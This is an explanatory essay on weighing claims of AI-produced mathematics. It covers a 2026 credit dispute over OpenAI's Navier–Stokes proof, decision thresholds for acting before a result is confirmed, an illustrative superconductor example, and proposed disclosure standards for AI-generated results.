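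In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. The company says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but it thinks this unlikely. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web.

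The two sides also disagree about a private call. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's name to be removed from the author list and threatened his career. Bubeck says that he never tried to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work, and that he was discussing who might write up OpenAI's proof. He apologised for asking why anyone would risk their career over such accusations. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports both accounts and notes that no independent process has tested either.

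The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI saw the drafts, even though it looks suspicious. OpenAI admits that the rumours prompted its effort, so it would have started when it did whether or not it had seen them. The similar method is also weak evidence, because both teams built on a published strategy. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown that solutions of related equations could break down under a rough force, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The official problem has versions that allow a smooth force, and OpenAI had assigned these to some of its agents.

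OpenAI's agents also proved that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. This favours the company's account, because the pair had not proved that result and so the agents could not have copied it from the pair's drafts. But the training cut-off does not rule out that the drafts influenced the new model, because OpenAI began training it on August 28, six days after the pair had checked their proof.

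TNW lists facts that would help settle the question: which products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain. The logs would show where the idea of a smooth force first appeared and which papers the agents had read. A full rerun would be expensive, since OpenAI's executives put the original cost in the "millions of dollars" (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026)). Rerunning the Euler problem would be much cheaper, since the original run took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes run would have taken 880,000 agent-hours if all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours.

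OpenAI's own account also shows how much people contributed. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the proof needed "very little human input", and he later said that nobody on his team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. But OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result, and used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group of agents to another. The agents seem to have supplied the new mathematics, while people directed a very large search. An announcement that mentions only one of these contributions misleads readers about what the system can do alone.

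OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were the first to prove the Euler result with a force, and it claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also credits Fan Zheng with the strategy behind the proof. The agents' success is therefore good evidence that they can complete a promising published research programme, but weaker evidence that they could have devised one.

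Lean may start to play a part in such disputes. Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that mathematicians had begun to use Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before writing it up in full. A time-stamp works only if other people can see it, and the pair's proof of August 22 stayed private for over two weeks. They could have published a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that practically no other file would match. The hash would have revealed nothing about the proof, but could later have shown that they had the proof when they published it. Researchers who discuss unpublished ideas with a chatbot could do the same with their notes before they begin.

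## Deciding how much to believe and when to act

People often have to decide what to do about a discovery before they can be sure of it. A software maintainer may need to respond to a reported flaw that nobody has confirmed, and a mathematician may want to use a theorem whose proof nobody yet understands. How confident they need to be depends on how harmful it would be to act on a false claim or fail to act on a true one.

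### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. Someone who acts on the claim loses *X* if it is false, and someone who ignores it loses *Y* if it is true. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*X* from acting and *pY* from ignoring the claim, so acting is better when

$$p > \frac{X}{X+Y}$$

If ignoring a real flaw is 200 times as bad as patching one that doesn't exist, a maintainer should patch whenever the probability that the flaw is real exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. That means patching some flaws that probably don't exist. Building on a false theorem wastes years of work. If that is 50 times as bad as waiting to use a true one, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%, so a mathematician should hold off on using some theorems that are probably true.

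The threshold odds are *X* to *Y*, which is 1 to 200 for the patch and 50 to 1 for the theorem. Starting from the same prior, the mathematician needs evidence 10,000 times as strong as the maintainer does, so two people who agree about the evidence can both be right when one acts and the other waits.

*X* and *Y* should include only losses that the other decision would have avoided. A maintainer who patches a real flaw still incurs the loss from patching, so the extra loss from ignoring the flaw is strictly 199. This correction barely changes the threshold here, but it would matter if the two losses were similar in size.

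The losses are usually guesses, but the decision may not depend on them much. If the loss from ignoring a flaw could be anywhere from 50 to 1,000, the threshold lies between 0.1% and 2%, and a report with a 15% chance of being right is above it either way. But the formula treats each claim separately, which a team with more reports than time can't do. If patching a doubtful flaw means leaving a likelier one open, the loss from leaving it open is part of *X*. Such a team should start with the reports that offer the largest expected reduction in damage per hour of work.

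Mathematicians can often lower the threshold by reducing *X*. For decades they proved theorems that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can treat any new result the same way. If a paper states that it depends on an unconfirmed theorem, the harm to its author from an error might be 5 instead of 50, which lowers the threshold from 98% to 83%. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts without a checked formal proof, which is perhaps 85% or 90% likely to be correct, would then be usable. Our confidence in the Riemann hypothesis itself has been above both thresholds since its certification.

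### When to wait

The threshold assumes that the choice is between acting now and never acting. Waiting is a third option, and it is valuable if a check is coming that could change the decision. Suppose the check will settle the matter in *t* days, and each day of delay costs *w* if the claim is true. For a claim above the threshold, waiting is better than acting at once when

$$t < \frac{(1-p)X}{p\,w}$$

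For instance, suppose a reported flaw has a 10% chance of being real, an unnecessary patch causes a loss of 1, and leaving a real flaw open causes a loss of 2 a day. Patching immediately has an expected loss of 0.9. Waiting three hours for a decisive check has an expected loss of 0.025, while waiting two months has an expected loss of 12. The maintainer should wait if the check will arrive within four and a half days and patch immediately otherwise. If the flaw has a 50% chance of being real, the limit drops to half a day.

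On Sunday, July 19, 2026, Alpöge announced that an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, from 1939, concerns when one can work out the input of a mathematical map from its output. The model found a map that met the conjecture's condition everywhere but sent three different starting points to the same place. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, the result had already passed a check in Lean when Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Because that decisive check came within hours, readers lost nothing by suspending judgment overnight.

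At the other extreme, Harald Helfgott claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. It was formally verified only in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Mathematicians who needed the result couldn't reasonably wait 13 years, but they could use it conditionally.

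Such waits are becoming much shorter. By November 9, 2026, Anthropic could formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours instead of 11 days. But a quick check must still be sound. Quanta Magazine also describes a May 2026 paper in which Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but which turned out to be full of errors. Checks by people, meanwhile, may become slower. Terence Tao has warned of "proof overload", in which results arrive faster than mathematicians can review them (The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*).

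When a decisive check is months away, it is usually best to take a reversible step. A maintainer can switch off the affected feature. A company that hears of a possible weakness in its encryption can list where it uses that encryption, which will be useful even if the weakness isn't real. Acting can also cause little disruption because nobody depends on the affected system, as when HAWK's designers withdrew it.

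A reader can suspend judgment on a claim and still think it unlikely. If they give it a 3% chance of being true, they should keep that estimate until better evidence arrives, rather than raise it to 50% or announce that the claim is false.

### An AI-designed superconductor

In this invented example, a company announces that its AI has designed a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. All figures are illustrative.

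The prior odds are 1 to 2,000. No known law of physics forbids such a material, but physicists have looked for one for decades, and earlier announcements have collapsed. The evidence then arrives in four stages:

- The announcement, from a company that wants publicity, has a likelihood ratio of only 5. The odds become 1 to 400.
- The company releases its raw data, with a ratio of 20. A superconductor has no electrical resistance and also expels magnetic fields, so a mistake would have to produce convincing measurements of both. The odds become 1 to 20.
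- Another laboratory makes the material from scratch and gets the same results, with a ratio of 40. The odds become 2 to 1.
- A second laboratory also succeeds, but it has borrowed some of the first one's methods, so the ratio is only 20. The odds become 40 to 1, or about 98%.

This calculation assumes that no single error could have affected all the measurements. Suppose instead that, if the material isn't a superconductor, there is a 1% chance that an impurity in a widely sold ingredient makes it behave like one in every test so far. If *R* is the combined ratio of the data and the replications without this problem, and *c* is the chance of the shared error, the corrected ratio is

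$$\frac{1}{c + (1-c)/R}$$

With all three pieces of evidence, *R* is 20 × 40 × 20, or 16,000, but the corrected ratio is about 99. The table shows the effects of this correction, a prior ten times lower, and both together.

| Evidence so far | Original calculation | With a shared error | With a lower prior | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Announcement | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.025% | 0.025% |
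| Raw data | 5% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| First replication | 67% | 18% | 17% | 2.2% |
| Second replication | 98% | 20% | 80% | 2.4% |

Someone who allows for the shared error should hardly react to the second replication, since it used the same ingredient. A better test would use ingredients from another source and a different way of detecting superconductivity. If the impurity couldn't affect that test and the test had a ratio of 40, a positive result would raise the 20% to 91%, and the 2.4% to about 50%. That result would bring readers who disagree about the shared error much closer to agreement than repeating the old test, which would barely narrow their disagreement.

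Failed replications count as well. Suppose a genuine recipe works half the time in a new laboratory, while a false one appears to work 1.25% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the recipe is genuine by 40, and a failure roughly halves them. One failure means little, but if ten independent laboratories tried and only one succeeded, their results together would cut the odds by a factor of about 11. A reader who heard only about the success would multiply the odds by 40.

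Different people should act at different points. A laboratory that can try the recipe at a cost of 1, and would gain 1,000 by being early to a real discovery, has a threshold of about 0.1%. In the original calculation, it should start as soon as it hears the announcement, even though the claim is almost certainly false. A manufacturer that would lose 100 by building a factory for a false superconductor, and 10 by starting a year late on a real one, has a threshold of 91%. It should build after the second replication in the original calculation and keep waiting in the other three calculations.

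Even 98% applies only to the claim that the material superconducts, not to whether the material is new or useful, or what part the AI played in designing it.

### Proposed public standards

Readers could estimate such figures more easily if announcers disclosed more, and in 2026 mathematicians proposed several disclosure standards. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), published on June 2, grew out of a conference at Leiden University. In September, after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the European Mathematical Society issued a statement about it. The next day, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration in which 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, objected to AI companies' use of open problems as benchmarks.

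OpenAI then approached some mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality. On September 29 the group published its requests in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026).

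A smaller project, VibeRegistry, rechecks proofs after their release. It runs Comparator and another checking tool on other people's Lean code and lets experts sign off on the formal statements, according to its developer's description in gasstationmanager's *Updates*.

| Standard | What it asks for | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Authors disclose their AI tools, take responsibility for correctness and citations, provide formal proofs where feasible, and publish in peer-reviewed venues | The International Mathematical Union and more than 3,000 signatories |
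| European Mathematical Society | Mathematicians settle questions of credit and deal with the "major problem" of models they can't use; no rule for checking results | The society itself |
| AGMAI | Companies publish the model's name, prompts, time, cost and failures, search the literature, formalise proofs as far as possible, and use a repository no AI company controls | The group's nine members and a plurality of the more than 600 people who answered its survey |
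| VibeRegistry | Lean code passes outside checks, and experts approve the formal statements | One developer, who works at Axiom |

Of these demands, AGMAI's is the most useful for judging a claim. It asks companies to say how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve and how they chose the problems. The European Mathematical Society's complaint also matters here, because outsiders without access to a model can't rerun it.

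OpenAI met some of AGMAI's requests a week later, when it released its 722 manuscripts. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives OpenAI's statistics on attempted problems and says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. But OpenAI identified the model only as "an internal frontier model" and put the papers in its own repository, though it said it was looking into alternatives that mathematicians would host.

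AGMAI had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, and OpenAI did not agree. The Association for Human Mathematics responded by urging mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM's *Statements* (2026)). The association's objection is to how OpenAI does research, and it gives no reason to think any particular theorem is false.

Other critics worry that the standards would burden correct results. Alper and colleagues themselves accept that choosing tools that respect the Leiden Declaration's values may delay results. Timothy Gowers writes in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that he attended the conference but didn't sign, partly because he doesn't want to insist on the present system of peer-reviewed journals. He also finds unreliable AI proofs less of a problem than in September 2025, because models make things up less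 and he had recently used an AI system to translate a complicated paper into Lean without knowing the language. Gowers is also a member of AGMAI, so his doubts about the declaration don't extend to disclosure in general.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote that the Fields medallists' objections "will not age well", because ideas of what counts as a valid proof have changed before (*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He may be right, but that is not an argument against publishing the number of failures.

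How much a standard delays true results depends on what it requires. Publishing the prompts, the cost and the number of failures should take hardly any time for a company that keeps proper records. Formalising a proof may now take days, and AGMAI lets a company release a clearly labelled paper without it if the delay would be unacceptable. Peer review often takes many months. Requiring it before release would keep correct, Lean-checked theorems from people who could use them, and reviewers can assess novelty and credit just as well afterwards.

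AGMAI has also objected to delay. In late October it called on OpenAI to release work that the company had been holding back until its Lean check was complete. OpenAI had said the check was finished, so the group saw "no scientific reason" to wait longer (quoted by theHigherGeometer).

A registry checks code that people have already released, so it doesn't delay anything. Its weak point is the shortage of experts to approve formal statements. VibeRegistry's developer also works for a company that announces formal proofs. This possible conflict of interest matters more for the choice of experts than for the automatic checks, which anyone can repeat.

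### A checklist

Too much doubt is also an error, and it is harder to notice because it looks like caution. Someone who always reserves a 5% chance for unknown mistakes in a Lean-checked theorem can never reach the 98% threshold in the earlier example. By the same reasoning, they could hardly build on ordinary published theorems, which have usually been checked less rigorously. When Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it said it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable (Quanta Magazine).

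A good protection against both kinds of error is to write down in advance what evidence would be enough to change one's mind. Someone who decided in October 2026 that a Lean proof confirmed by outsiders would settle the Riemann hypothesis had no good reason to ask for more in late November.

| Step | Commonest error |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the original announcement and write down exactly what it claims about correctness, novelty, importance, AI origin and typicality. | Judging a headline, or taking evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another |
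| 2. Set a prior from recent, similar claims. | Excessive doubt: relying on the failures of older systems, or setting the prior at zero |
| 3. Find out how many attempts the system made and who chose which results to announce. | Treating a list of successes as a success rate |
| 4. Look for a check that a wrong result would almost never pass, and find out who ran it. | Being impressed by confident wording, famous names or the length of a proof |
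| 5. Multiply the likelihood ratios, allowing for errors that several checks could share. | Counting copies of one witness as independent witnesses |
| 6. Judge novelty and AI origin on their own evidence. | Assuming that a correct result must be new, or that a similar earlier idea proves copying |
| 7. Work out the threshold for the decision at hand. | Using one standard of proof for every decision, or waiting for certainty when acting is cheap |
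| 8. Wait if a decisive check is close. If it is far off, take a step that can be reversed. | Taking a public position on the first day and then defending it |
| 9. Update when new evidence arrives, in whichever direction it points. | Excessive doubt: inventing a new requirement after the result has passed the agreed check |
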